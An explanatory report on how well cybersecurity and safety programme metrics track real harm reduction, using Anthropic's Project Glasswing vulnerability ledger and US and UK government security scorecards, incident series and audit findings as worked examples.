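# How well performance metrics for cybersecurity and safety programmes track real progress

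## What a performance metric measures, from spending to harm

A performance metric is a number that an organisation tracks over time to judge how well a piece of work is going. Ministries and companies use these numbers to set budgets and tell the public whether a programme is succeeding. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a measure, which is any objective quantity obtained by measuring, from a metric, which tracks progress towards a target. For example, the share of laptops with current software is a measure, and it becomes a metric when a manager sets a target of 95% by June.

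Cybersecurity programmes, and more recently AI safety programmes, report many metrics. These programmes aim to reduce harm, such as stolen money or a hospital that cannot operate, but most of their metrics measure something that comes earlier and is easier to count. Anyone who wants to know whether harm is falling therefore has to work out how the metrics relate to it.

### The chain and its links

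Evaluators usually draw the connection between spending and harm as a chain. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the audit office of the US Congress, calls this diagram a logic model. It shows the inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes that a programme's designers expect. In security, the chain starts with spending, which pays for work. An *activity count* measures how much work people did, such as the number of staff trained or reports issued. An *output* is what the work directly produced, such as flaws fixed. An *intermediate measure* describes a property of the protected system that ought to affect harm, such as the time it takes to detect an intruder. The *outcome* is the harm itself: money lost, services stopped, people hurt.

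Each step from spending to reduced harm depends on conditions. Money produces extra work only if it reaches people who have the skill and time to do it and would not have done it anyway. Work produces output only if it is competent and somebody can act on it, so a warning that nobody reads achieves nothing. An output changes the state of the protected systems only if it reaches the machines in use. The link between better-defended systems and reduced harm is the hardest to establish. Better defences reduce harm only if attackers were using the weakness that the programme removed, or soon would have been, and have no other way in that is about as easy.

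Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, shows how little people know about that last link. It very probably reduces break-ins, but Scott (2024) points out in *Counting the Costs in Cybersecurity* that nobody knows how widespread it must become before losses fall noticeably, or by how much they would fall. A rising adoption rate shows progress on an intermediate measure, but its effect on harm remains a hypothesis until someone tests it against loss data.

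### A worked example: Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models, publishes enough about one of its programmes for outsiders to trace part of the chain from spending to harm. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* puts the spending at up to $100 million in usage credits for the company's own product, plus $4 million in donations.

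The company also runs its models over open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports what it finds to the people in charge of each project, the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) tracks these findings on a public dashboard with an itemised ledger underneath. On 2 November 2026 the totals were:

| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw the models produced, before any check |
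| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that drew a response from the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings for which the maintainer has released a fix |

Every row except the last is an activity count. The last is an output, and there the chain of figures stops.

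The headline number, 37,966, counts suspected vulnerabilities. Outside firms have examined about 17% of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That rate is high, but it cannot be assumed to hold for the unexamined candidates or for the reports sent without review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had rejected 19 of 34 published Anthropic reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The other nine were awaiting assessment.

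Anthropic describes the number of confirmed findings as a proxy for impact. A *proxy* is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, on the assumption that the two rise and fall together. That assumption is weak here, because somebody else may have already reported a confirmed finding, or the maintainer may never fix it. Anthropic considers the number of patches, or released fixes, a more reliable proxy, but critics have challenged that number the most.

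VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 entries marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers without a fix on record. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, a trend that Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind the VulnCheck review, calls damning. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the gap between 217 and a higher count of 629 to different definitions. The lower count covers entries labelled as fixed in the ledger, while the higher one includes every reported finding for which a fix has since come out, whether or not the maintainer ever answered.

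The choice of denominator matters even more. The share fixed is 0.6% if 217 is divided by all candidates, but 12% if 629 is divided by all reports. Dividing by reports is the better test of whether reports lead to fixes, because maintainers cannot fix what nobody has sent them. Dividing by candidates mostly measures Anthropic's backlog. The denominators are easy to confuse. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276 unique findings in the ledger, but it is 92% of those findings and 13% of the candidates.

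Garrity also misreads a jump in duplicate entries, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump reflects double counting inside the programme. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November as a result. Both sides' figures leave out what partners repair in their own products. The network company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its systems, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

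Judging whether 629 is a lot requires a *baseline*, which is the level and trend of a measure before the programme began. Here, that would be the number of serious flaws that the same projects fixed each month before Anthropic started looking. The dashboard has no such figure, since it covers only what Anthropic's models have found. When it opened in May, it showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the May figures are not a baseline because the programme had already begun.

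Flaws that remain exploitable are even harder to count. No fix is known for 4,458 reported findings, though an unknown number of those are false alarms. Even after a fix is released, each user has to install it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites, and the developers released a fix within three days, as Dr. Web's *Ghost-CMS-Hack* (2026) recounts. In May the Chinese security firm Qianxin detected attackers using the same flaw to plant malicious code on more than 700 sites. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 17 of the compromised sites had since updated to the latest version. But an update does not remove code that attackers have already stored in a site's pages, so those 17 would have been wrongly counted as safe under an intermediate measure such as "share of sites on the current version".

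More than 57,000 websites use Ghost, according to TechRadar's *Ghost CMS flaw hijacked to target hundreds of websites with ClickFix attacks* (2026), so the attackers reached a little over 1% of them. The 57,000 is the *exposure*, meaning the amount of use, systems, hours or people at risk. Dividing a count by the exposure gives a rate. Differences in exposure also make some fixes worth far more than others. Anthropic's models found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Fixing that flaw adds one to the total number of patches, just as fixing Ghost's does.

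What readers of the ledger would most like to know is how much harm the programme prevented. For a single fix, that amount is roughly

(chance that attackers would have used the flaw) × (systems that installed the fix in time) × (loss per attacked system).

None of these terms appear on the dashboard. Estimating the chance of attack requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened without the programme, and so does deciding whether Anthropic deserves credit for the fix. In an earlier review, VulnCheck found several ledger entries where the patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, and an OpenSSL case where another company, AISLE, had already supplied the repair. Anthropic now counts a patch only if it comes out after the report. This excludes the clearest cases, but a fix that was already under way when Anthropic reported the flaw still counts.

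Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator because they arrive long after the discovery of a flaw. But they come early relative to harm, so they might serve as a *leading indicator*, a measure that should change before the outcome does. So might the time between report and fix, which The Indian Express put at about two weeks for serious flaws. A leading indicator is useful only if someone has shown that it is linked to the outcome, and nobody has yet shown that more or faster patches in these projects are followed by fewer break-ins.

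### Three questions that need different data

People who consult a metric may want to know whether the programme did the work, whether the situation improved, or whether the programme caused the improvement. GAO has a separate kind of study for each question: process, outcome and impact evaluation.

The programme's own records are enough to establish whether it did the work, if outsiders can check them. Anthropic's ledger is a good example, because the company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, and anyone can later confirm that the details match the fingerprint.

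Those records cannot show whether the situation has improved. For Ghost, that would require the number of compromised sites per thousand in use, tracked from before the programme began. Website owners and security firms hold this data. Measuring the programme's effect would also require an estimate of what would have happened to the same sites without it, perhaps based on similar software that Anthropic never scanned. Break-ins may fall because a criminal gang has dissolved, even if the programme achieved nothing, and they may rise during a programme that is working well if they would otherwise have risen faster.

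### Why security is harder to measure than most services

A security programme succeeds when harm doesn't happen, but harm can be absent for several reasons. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on two. Garrity offers this as evidence against the claim that the flaws were dangerous. But the ratio would be the same if maintainers had fixed dangerous flaws before anyone exploited them, or if attackers were exploiting some without anyone noticing. The count of two is also a poor guide to damage, because one of those flaws, the Ghost flaw, affected 700 sites.

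Some organisations try to count the attacks that failed. Scott cites the 36 million email breach attempts that the Pentagon was said to stop each day in 2018, and Microsoft's figure of 300 million daily attacks on its customers, many of them probably automated scans and phishing emails. These totals depend mostly on what the organisation counts as an attack. Attackers also adapt to defences, so last year's link between a protective measure and harm may no longer hold.

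Some intrusions go unnoticed. The attackers in the Ghost campaign used a commercial cloaking service that showed security scanners a harmless page and real visitors the malicious one. Qianxin warned the owners of the hacked sites, but most did not respond, according to Security.NL's *700 websites gehackt via Ghost CMS-lek en voorzien van ClickFix-code*. The *detection rate* is the share of real incidents that someone notices, and the *reporting rate* is the share of noticed incidents that someone reports. A published incident total equals the true number multiplied by both rates, so it can rise simply because defenders have started to look harder.

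Some officials have given up on measuring outcomes because of these difficulties. When auditors criticised the US National Cybersecurity Strategy for having no outcome measures, the White House cyber office answered that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". Scott disagrees and has the stronger argument. Nobody can reliably measure how secure a system is before an attack, but ransom payments and hours of downtime can be counted afterwards, though imperfectly. Rosenzweig (2019), in *Progress in Cybersecurity*, proposed measuring how quickly a system came back online instead of which intrusions it prevented. People can at least observe and time a recovery. Rosenzweig concedes that recovery time would be a poor test for something like the control of nuclear weapons.

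### What activity counts are good for

Activity counts are often the best numbers available for running the work from week to week. From the drop between 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviewed, a manager can see that the queue is at human review, which Anthropic identifies as the limiting step. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a service through which maintainers can request a scan and sort the results themselves. This moves the queue to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports down. Any strain on them would show first in another activity count, the number of reports still waiting for an answer.

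Schroeder and colleagues advise organisations never to retire such counts completely, because they record what exists and what still needs improvement. They also show where a programme's money went, which an auditor can check without any theory of how attackers behave. For example, the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic donated $4 million, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

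Even careful guides sometimes mislabel spending or activity as results. Schroeder and colleagues give the percentage of an organisation's budget that goes to security controls as a general example of an impact measure. That percentage measures spending, the first step in the chain from spending to harm. A company could double it and suffer just as many break-ins as before.

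## Checking what a government cybersecurity scorecard counts

Governments usually report on security through scorecards, which gather dozens or hundreds of metrics and often condense them into a grade. A good grade can look like evidence of safety even when most of the metrics behind it count paperwork. Readers can check a scorecard by asking, for each metric, what would have to happen for it to improve. The answer shows where the metric belongs in the chain from spending to harm. For example, staff can raise an activity count by signing a form, but an outcome improves only when people lose less money, data or service. Who supplies the number also matters, as does whether they gain from a good one.

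### What US agencies report

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, or FISMA, requires every agency in the US executive branch to run a security programme and report on it. Every quarter, each agency's chief information officer answers hundreds of data requests from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Once a year, the agency's inspector general, an auditor independent of its managers, makes a separate assessment.

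GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) covers both kinds of reporting at 23 large civilian agencies. It leaves out the Department of Defense, which classifies its figures. The table sorts some of the metrics that chief information officers reported for fiscal 2022.

| Metric | Result | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that an official has authorised to operate | 5,959 of 6,218 | Activity count |
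| Systems that a red team (staff who imitate real attackers) has tested | 318 of 6,218 | Activity count |
| Systems whose incident response plan the agency has tested | 76% | Activity count |
| Agencies with a centralised system for installing software fixes | 60% | Output |
| Systems that use multifactor authentication | 85% | Intermediate measure |
| Systems that encrypt stored data | 79% | Intermediate measure |
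| Average time to resolve an incident | 20 days | Intermediate measure |

Nothing in the table is an outcome. The first row is the closest to pure paperwork. An authorisation is a senior official's decision to run a system and accept the risk, and an official can sign one for a weak system. The classification of encryption depends on what is counted. The number of systems an agency encrypted this year would be an output, but the share encrypted on a given date describes the state of its systems. Even that share can mislead, because it gives a single server the same weight as a network of 100,000 devices.

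Most agencies took less than the average of 20 days, but two took 131 and 168 days. Timing also normally starts when somebody notices an incident, so the time an intruder spends undetected does not lengthen the average.

All the percentages depend on the agency knowing what it owns. MeriTalk's *GAO: Most Agencies Fall Short on Cyber Requirements for Networked Devices* reports that only 15 of the 22 civilian agencies GAO reviewed in September 2026 had an inventory of their networked devices, such as sensors and building controls. The original deadline had passed two years earlier. When an agency finds forgotten, unprotected devices, its protected share falls, even though it is now better able to defend them.

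### What a maturity level means

Inspectors general use a scale of five maturity levels. At level 1 (ad hoc), staff improvise. At level 2 (defined), the agency has written policies but applies them unevenly. At level 3 (consistently implemented), it applies them throughout but lacks measures of whether they work. At level 4 (managed and measurable), it collects such measures and uses them to make changes. At level 5 (optimized), the practices are routine across the agency, which regularly updates them as threats and needs change.

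OMB treats level 4 as the threshold for an effective programme. Level 4 differs from level 3 in requiring the agency to measure its own effectiveness, so an agency could learn from good data that its defences are poor, start to repair them, and earn a 4. The levels describe how well managers run the programme. Good management probably leads to better protection, but a maturity level is at best an intermediate measure until someone compares it with actual breaches.

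For fiscal 2022, the inspectors general gave each agency a level for five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The scorecard has since grown to six functions, now including governance, and ten narrower domains, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). After scoring the functions, each inspector general rates the whole programme as effective or not effective.

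In 2022 inspectors general judged 15 of the 23 programmes ineffective, down from 18 the year before. They have no fixed rule for turning levels into a verdict, and the guidance lets them accept level 3 as effective given an agency's mission and resources. In 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education both scored 3 on all five functions, but only the Environmental Protection Agency was judged effective. Because of such inconsistencies, GAO asked OMB in March 2022 for a more precise overall scale, and OMB refused.

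The published scores suggest that discretion distorted the verdicts little in those two years. A simple rule, under which a programme passes if at least three of its five functions reach level 4, reproduces every verdict except the Environmental Protection Agency's. But the trend depends heavily on the rule. If a programme had to reach level 4 on all five functions, the number of agencies passing would have fallen from two in 2021 to one in 2022, whereas the number officially rated effective rose from five to eight. The inspectors general also used a different set of questions in 2022, because OMB had told them to assess only a core group of metrics that year.

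OMB's annual reports to Congress on major incidents provide some of the data needed to test whether agencies rated effective suffer fewer serious breaches. Civilian agencies had three major incidents in fiscal 2022, at the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Education and the Treasury's tax agency. The Agriculture incident exposed the personal details of 69,708 people. Of the three departments, only Education had a programme rated effective that year. That is close to the overall share of eight out of 23, as one would expect if the ratings had no bearing on breaches, but three incidents are far too few to settle the matter.

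### What the people who use the metrics think of them

Twelve of 24 chief information officers' offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general told GAO that the FISMA metrics do not always measure effectiveness accurately. The chief information officers have a motive to criticise the metrics, since most of their programmes had received poor ratings, but the inspectors general, who assign those ratings, were nearly as sceptical.

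The chief information officers complained most about missing targets. Twenty-one of the 24 offices wanted the metrics tied clearly to performance goals. Fifteen said that the metrics on "ground truth" testing, which includes authorised attempts to break in, had no specific targets. The figures from those tests are only measures under NIST's distinction between measures and metrics. An agency that has red-teamed 5% of its systems cannot tell from the scorecard whether it has done well. A target of 100% would probably waste skilled people's time on trivial systems, so someone has to decide which systems matter enough to test.

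Fifteen of the chief information officers' offices and nine of 24 inspectors general also wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance. Several inspectors general said the audits should reflect how well an agency handles real attacks rather than how well it writes policies.

GAO recommended that OMB link the metrics to goals, take account of risk and agency size, and add metrics on the causes of weak programmes, such as a failure to hold managers accountable. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. In January 2025 it told GAO that it was taking action but gave no details. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in February 2025.

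### Top marks and overdue repairs at the tax agency

An agency can correctly receive both an excellent mark and an alarming one on the same scorecard. In September 2026 the inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, rated the IRS's security programme not effective. *The IRS's Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reached the same conclusion.

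The IRS nevertheless received level 5, the highest possible, for handling incidents. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* attributes this score to the agency's ability to rearrange its network during an attack to isolate and mislead intruders. The agency's average score for the protect function was only 2.6. Six of the seven systems the auditors sampled had critical flaws left unrepaired for more than the permitted 30 days, as FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says* also reports.

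These two results concern different stages of an attack. Unrepaired flaws make it easier for attackers to get in, while incident handling limits the damage once someone notices them. A strong response can partly make up for slow repairs, but only if the agency detects the attack, and the IRS also failed on the detect function. Averaging the two marks would produce a middling score that describes neither repairs nor incident handling accurately.

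Both marks have limits. Level 5 credits the agency with a capability, but the better measure is how much damage it prevents when attackers get in. The finding on repairs is based on seven systems. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, the share of all IRS systems with overdue critical flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to more than 99%. A system also fails this test if it has a single overdue flaw, so the figure doesn't show how many flaws there are or whether attackers can reach them.

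The overall verdict stayed the same from one year to the next despite some improvement. In 2025, 53 of the 389 IRS systems with sensitive data were not sending activity logs to the agency's central monitoring tool. A year later the figure was 16 of 413, so the unmonitored share fell from about 14% to 4%.

A target alone does not make a metric useful. OMB wanted 80% of each agency's networked assets to run solely on the newer version of the internet's addressing system by the end of fiscal 2025. The IRS managed less than 1%, because the Treasury's chief information officer had told it to delay the switch to avoid disrupting public services. This is a bad failure on the scorecard, but the delay may have been better for the people who depend on those services.

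### Counting workshops while agencies miss the deadline

A programme to secure the cloud software that agencies use for email and documents shows the same gap between activity and result. In December 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian agencies, ordered them to adopt a list of safe settings by June 2025. CISA then held more than 80 outreach sessions for 1,000 participants and recorded over 130,000 downloads of its assessment tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements*.

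The programme looked successful by those activity counts, with an average of almost 1,300 downloads for each of the 102 agencies covered. Yet 53 agencies missed the April 2025 deadline for deploying the required tools across their cloud systems, and 88 missed the June deadline for adopting the settings. In February 2026, 78 agencies had still not adopted all of the settings, according to an inspector general's review reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026).

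The inspector general concluded that compliance "had not improved", even though the figures show ten more agencies in full compliance. The metric also treats an agency that adopted every setting but one as a failure, the same as an agency that adopted none, so the other 78 agencies might have adopted many more settings between June and February without changing the total. The share of settings in place at each agency would be more informative.

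In the review, the inspector general blames CISA's lack of power to enforce its orders and warns that the missing settings make preventable attacks more likely. The warning is plausible, since the settings include multifactor authentication and a block on outdated ways of logging in. But the evidence Starks reports concerns compliance. To show that the missed deadline led to harm, the inspector general would need to compare break-ins at agencies that adopted the settings with break-ins at agencies that did not.

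### The 69 initiatives of the US national strategy

FISMA metrics apply to individual agencies. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 had wider aims, such as disrupting criminal gangs and protecting power and water supplies. Its implementation plan, published that July, listed 69 initiatives, each with a lead agency and a completion date. GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) examines how the White House cyber office, which coordinated the plan, intended to measure success.

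The office planned to measure performance by the percentage of initiatives that agencies completed on time. By the end of fiscal 2023, they had finished 10 of the 11 then due. Some initiatives required publishing a document, such as a new cyber strategy for the Department of Defense, while another called for disrupting ransomware, which criminals use to lock up a victim's data and demand payment. All of them counted equally. Agencies could have completed all 69 initiatives on time even if losses to ransomware had doubled.

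GAO criticised the plan for lacking outcome measures, and the office replied, as quoted earlier, that the field has none. In its written response, it also called the matter an open research problem. A spokesperson nevertheless told reporters that the office was "aggressively and effectively implementing" the strategy, according to CyberScoop's *National cybersecurity plans lack performance measures and estimated costs, GAO says*. The evidence then available supported that claim only in the sense that agencies were completing their tasks.

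GAO gave three examples of measures the office could adopt. The first was the number of threat alerts the government produces from companies' incident reports, along with a survey of how the alerts had affected recipients' security. The second was the number of operations to disrupt attackers and how fast a joint task force could coordinate them. The third was the number and dollar value of ransomware incidents. The Treasury already collects this data, and the dollar value for 2021 was about $886 million.

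The office objected that these were outputs. Scott makes a similar criticism of GAO's suggestions, and both are right about most of the list. The numbers of alerts and disruption operations are outputs. The speed of coordination measures how well the task force works, but doesn't show whether gangs steal less. The survey comes closer to measuring that, although people who receive free alerts may overrate them, and few could know which attacks the alerts had stopped.

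GAO did identify one real outcome measure, the ransomware figure. It tracks money lost to criminals, which the strategy was meant to reduce. The figure needs careful interpretation because the Treasury can count only the incidents it learns about, and losses might fall for reasons unrelated to the strategy. The same problems apply to outcome data in most areas of policy.

### The same finding since 2013

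GAO had been making this complaint for more than a decade. In February 2013, it found that the government's cybersecurity strategy documents lacked milestones and performance measures. White House staff agreed that more needed to be done but saw little benefit in another strategy document. OMB published a new plan for civilian agencies in October 2015, and GAO accepted it as an answer to its recommendation. But in September 2020, GAO reported that the next national strategy, from 2018, again lacked performance measures.

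The government's planning has improved somewhat. The 2013 documents lacked even milestones, whereas the 2023 plan had a date for every initiative and monthly meetings to check on them. GAO's criticism has therefore narrowed to the lack of outcome measures. The government can now tell whether it has done what it promised, which is an improvement even if it still cannot tell whether the promises were the right ones.

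GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to the new head of the cyber office, lists the recommendation on outcome measures as still open. Officials told GAO in August 2025 that they were developing such measures and intended to include them in the 2026 update of the plan. A September 2023 recommendation on outcome measures for eight initiatives to share threat information was also open.

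An update meets the recommendation if it reports a measure of harm, such as money lost or hours of interrupted service, along with its value in an earlier year and the government's target for it. A longer list of completion dates would not qualify, nor would a count of alerts under the heading "outcomes".

The same check applies to GAO's own record. GAO reports in the letter that it has made 4,310 recommendations on cybersecurity since 2010 and that 515 remained open in August 2025, so about 88% were no longer open. But from 2017 to 2022, inspectors general rated no more than eight of the 23 civilian programmes effective in any year. The ratings might have been worse without GAO, but the number of closed recommendations can't show whether they would have been.

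### Independent assessment in the United Kingdom

British auditors found similar problems and also reported a change in who does the measuring. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, examined the UK's national cybersecurity programme for 2016 to 2021 and found weak evidence of what it was achieving and a weak baseline. A baseline is hard to repair afterwards because nobody can go back and survey the country's defences in 2016.

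By January 2025, when the National Audit Office published its report, the government had stopped relying on departments to assess the security of their own critical systems. Independent reviewers assessed them instead, under a scheme called GovAssure. They examined 58 systems in 2023–24 and found significant gaps.

The reviewers check whether systems have the right protections, so their findings are intermediate measures, as the departments' own assessments were. The numbers are now more reliable, because a department that grades itself has reasons to be generous and may not know about its own weaknesses. But the switch to outside reviewers also makes scores harder to compare over time. If scores drop after the switch, security may have declined, or the earlier scores may have been too high. Having both groups assess the same systems for a year would help to distinguish between these explanations.

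### Why officials defend these metrics

Officials have good reasons to keep many of their existing metrics. OMB told GAO that it cannot change all the metrics substantially from year to year, because that would make it impossible to measure progress. It also opposed separate metrics for large and small agencies, saying they would make agencies harder to compare. Keeping a mediocre metric for ten years can be more useful than switching to a better one every two years.

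Comparisons between agencies are harder to defend. Officials at the National Science Foundation, a small agency with high ratings, told GAO that their size made it easier to meet the requirements and fix problems. Eleven of 24 chief information officers' offices and 10 of 24 inspectors general wanted the metrics to account for agency size. Even though every agency answers the same questions, some of the difference between a small agency's results and those of a department with many divisions comes from the difficulty of the job.

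There is also a tension in OMB's position. It wants uniform metrics so that agencies remain comparable, but it defends the loose overall verdict because it lets inspectors general consider each agency's circumstances. These views are compatible only if nobody compares the verdicts, but in practice the headlines give the number of programmes judged effective.

Another reason to measure activity and protections is that agencies can control them. A chief information officer can decide to install multifactor authentication, but cannot control whether a foreign intelligence service attacks this year. In June 2023 attackers based in China got into email accounts at the Departments of State and Commerce by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft 365. A scorecard based only on breaches would have marked both departments down for Microsoft's flaw, while an agency with worse defences that nobody attacked would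 have done well.

This argument is persuasive for individual agencies, but much less so for the offices that set the rules. OMB and CISA decide which protections everyone must install, and the White House cyber office coordinates the national plan. Agencies can reasonably answer for following those instructions, but the people who wrote them must answer for whether they reduce harm, which completion rates don't measure.

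## Setting a baseline and making counts comparable over time

Officials can show that their rules reduce harm only by comparing harm today with harm before the rules existed. The result depends heavily on the starting year. US federal agencies reported 35,277 security incidents in fiscal 2017, 28,581 in 2019 and 32,211 in 2023. The 2023 figure is 9% lower than in 2017 but 13% higher than in 2019. A baseline therefore needs several years of data, and programme managers should choose it before they see any results.

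Even a long series of counts misleads if the counts can change while security stays the same. This happens when the people compiling the series change the unit they count or the definition of an incident, when exposure grows, or when people notice and report a larger share of incidents.

### The unit behind a percentage

An official at one US agency gave GAO an example of how a percentage can depend on the unit counted. Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth is a network of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data and encrypt none of it. The agency can truthfully report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, but only nine of its 100,009 devices do, or about 0.009%.

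The choice of unit also affects what managers are tempted to do. If the agency set up ten more encrypted single-server systems, its score would rise from 90% to 95%, but the 100,000 devices would be as exposed as before. Counting devices removes that temptation. However, one server can hold more personal records than thousands of phones, so if the harm is theft of personal data, the share of records encrypted is a better measure than the share of systems or devices.

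Incident totals have the same weakness. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) lists 11 major incidents, each counted once regardless of severity. In one, a ransomware attack on a health department contractor exposed the data of more than 2.8 million people. In another, an attacker controlled a Treasury employee's account for about 15 hours but reached no information. The tax agency's accidental release of forms from tax-exempt bodies appears in both 2022 and 2023, because staff corrected the public server but left the faulty data on another machine, and it went out again. These were two leaks caused by one underlying mistake, so the correct total depends on which is being counted.

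### Allowing for exposure

A growing organisation will usually have more incidents even if each device is as safe as before. If an agency goes from 10,000 laptops to 15,000 and its infections rise from 100 to 120, the count rises by 20%, but the rate falls from 10 to 8 per thousand laptops. The rate is the better guide to how well the agency protects each laptop, though the count is more useful for estimating how much cleaning up its staff must do.

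Rates can mislead too, especially when the denominator changes fast. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over double the total for all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

A higher total means defenders have more material to sort through, but it doesn't necessarily mean software has become less safe. VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI, which can find flaws that have been in code for ten years.

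The steady 1.4% suggests that the newly recorded flaws are about as attractive to attackers as earlier ones. Because the total has doubled, the same share means about twice as many exploited flaws (1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025). The share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. Neither the share nor the count measures the number of victims.

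### When better reporting looks like worse security

Changes in detection and reporting rates can make the number of reported incidents rise while the actual number falls. Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents in the first year. Victims notice half of them and report 60% of those, so the authorities hear of 30%, or 300. The government then runs a campaign that improves both defences and reporting. In the second year there are 800 incidents, but victims notice 62.5% of them and report 80% of those, so the authorities hear of 50%, or 400.

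| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Share that reaches the authorities | 30% | 50% | +67% |
| Published count | 300 | 400 | +33% |

The campaign reduced incidents and increased the share reported, but the published count makes it look like a failure. Because the reported share rose from 30% to 50%, the count would have fallen only if true incidents had fallen by more than 40%. Conversely, a government that cut its monitoring budget could announce fewer incidents every year even if the true number had not fallen.

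An incomplete count can still show a trend if the share of incidents it misses stays about the same. For example, if incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 and the authorities heard of 30% of them in both years, they would record 300 and then 240, which is the correct 20% fall.

### The federal incident series

GAO described the federal series as a slight decline, from 35,277 incidents in 2017 to 30,659 in 2022. The total then rose to 32,211 in 2023, an increase that OMB puts at 9.9%. Part of that increase comes from OMB's correction of the 2022 total to 29,319. Against the original figure, the increase is 5.1%. Anyone using the series needs to check which version they have, because GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024), published in the same month as OMB's correction, still gives 30,659.

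Extending the series beyond 2023 is difficult. GAO's web page *Cybersecurity* gives 2023 as its latest year for incidents, though it has other figures from as late as February 2026. HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* reports that CISA triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025. That figure does not continue the series because it counts the cases CISA handled rather than those federal agencies reported.

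Agencies told OMB that the 2023 increase came mainly from better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they track incidents. When the total fell by 8% in 2019, the government's annual report linked the fall to the growing maturity of agencies' security programmes, according to Security Magazine. Both explanations may be correct, but together they allow either a rise or a fall to be read as progress. The 2019 report, however, warned that fewer incidents did not mean a smaller threat.

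Some evidence supports the detection explanation. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* recounts a 2018 White House review which found that only 27% of agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of data. By the end of fiscal 2023, CISA had installed more than 750,000 copies of software that watches individual computers for signs of intrusion. Of the 54 agencies that received it, 40 were outside the group of 24 large ones. Reported incidents rose by 34% at the smaller agencies and by 9% at the large ones, as one would expect if new detection tools were driving the increase. But the smaller agencies had only 738 incidents in total, so they explain little of the overall rise.

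Inspectors general, however, gave agencies lower marks for incident detection and analysis in 2023 than the year before. OMB reports that 96% of civilian agencies improved their "Detect" score, but for the large agencies that score covers whether they carry out exercises such as red-team tests, not how many intrusions they catch.

A small improvement in noticing and reporting incidents could account for the whole increase. If agencies had noticed and reported 50% of their incidents in 2022 and 55% in 2023, the reported total would have risen by 10% with no change in the number of successful attacks. Nobody has published the actual percentages, so the direction of the true trend is unknown.

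Breaking the total down by severity gives several different trends for the same two years.

| Incidents | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 16,449 | 14,086 |
| Minor | 12,139 | 17,535 |
| Low priority | 491 | 348 |
| Medium priority | 1 | 31 |
| Major, under a separate legal definition | 3 | 11 |

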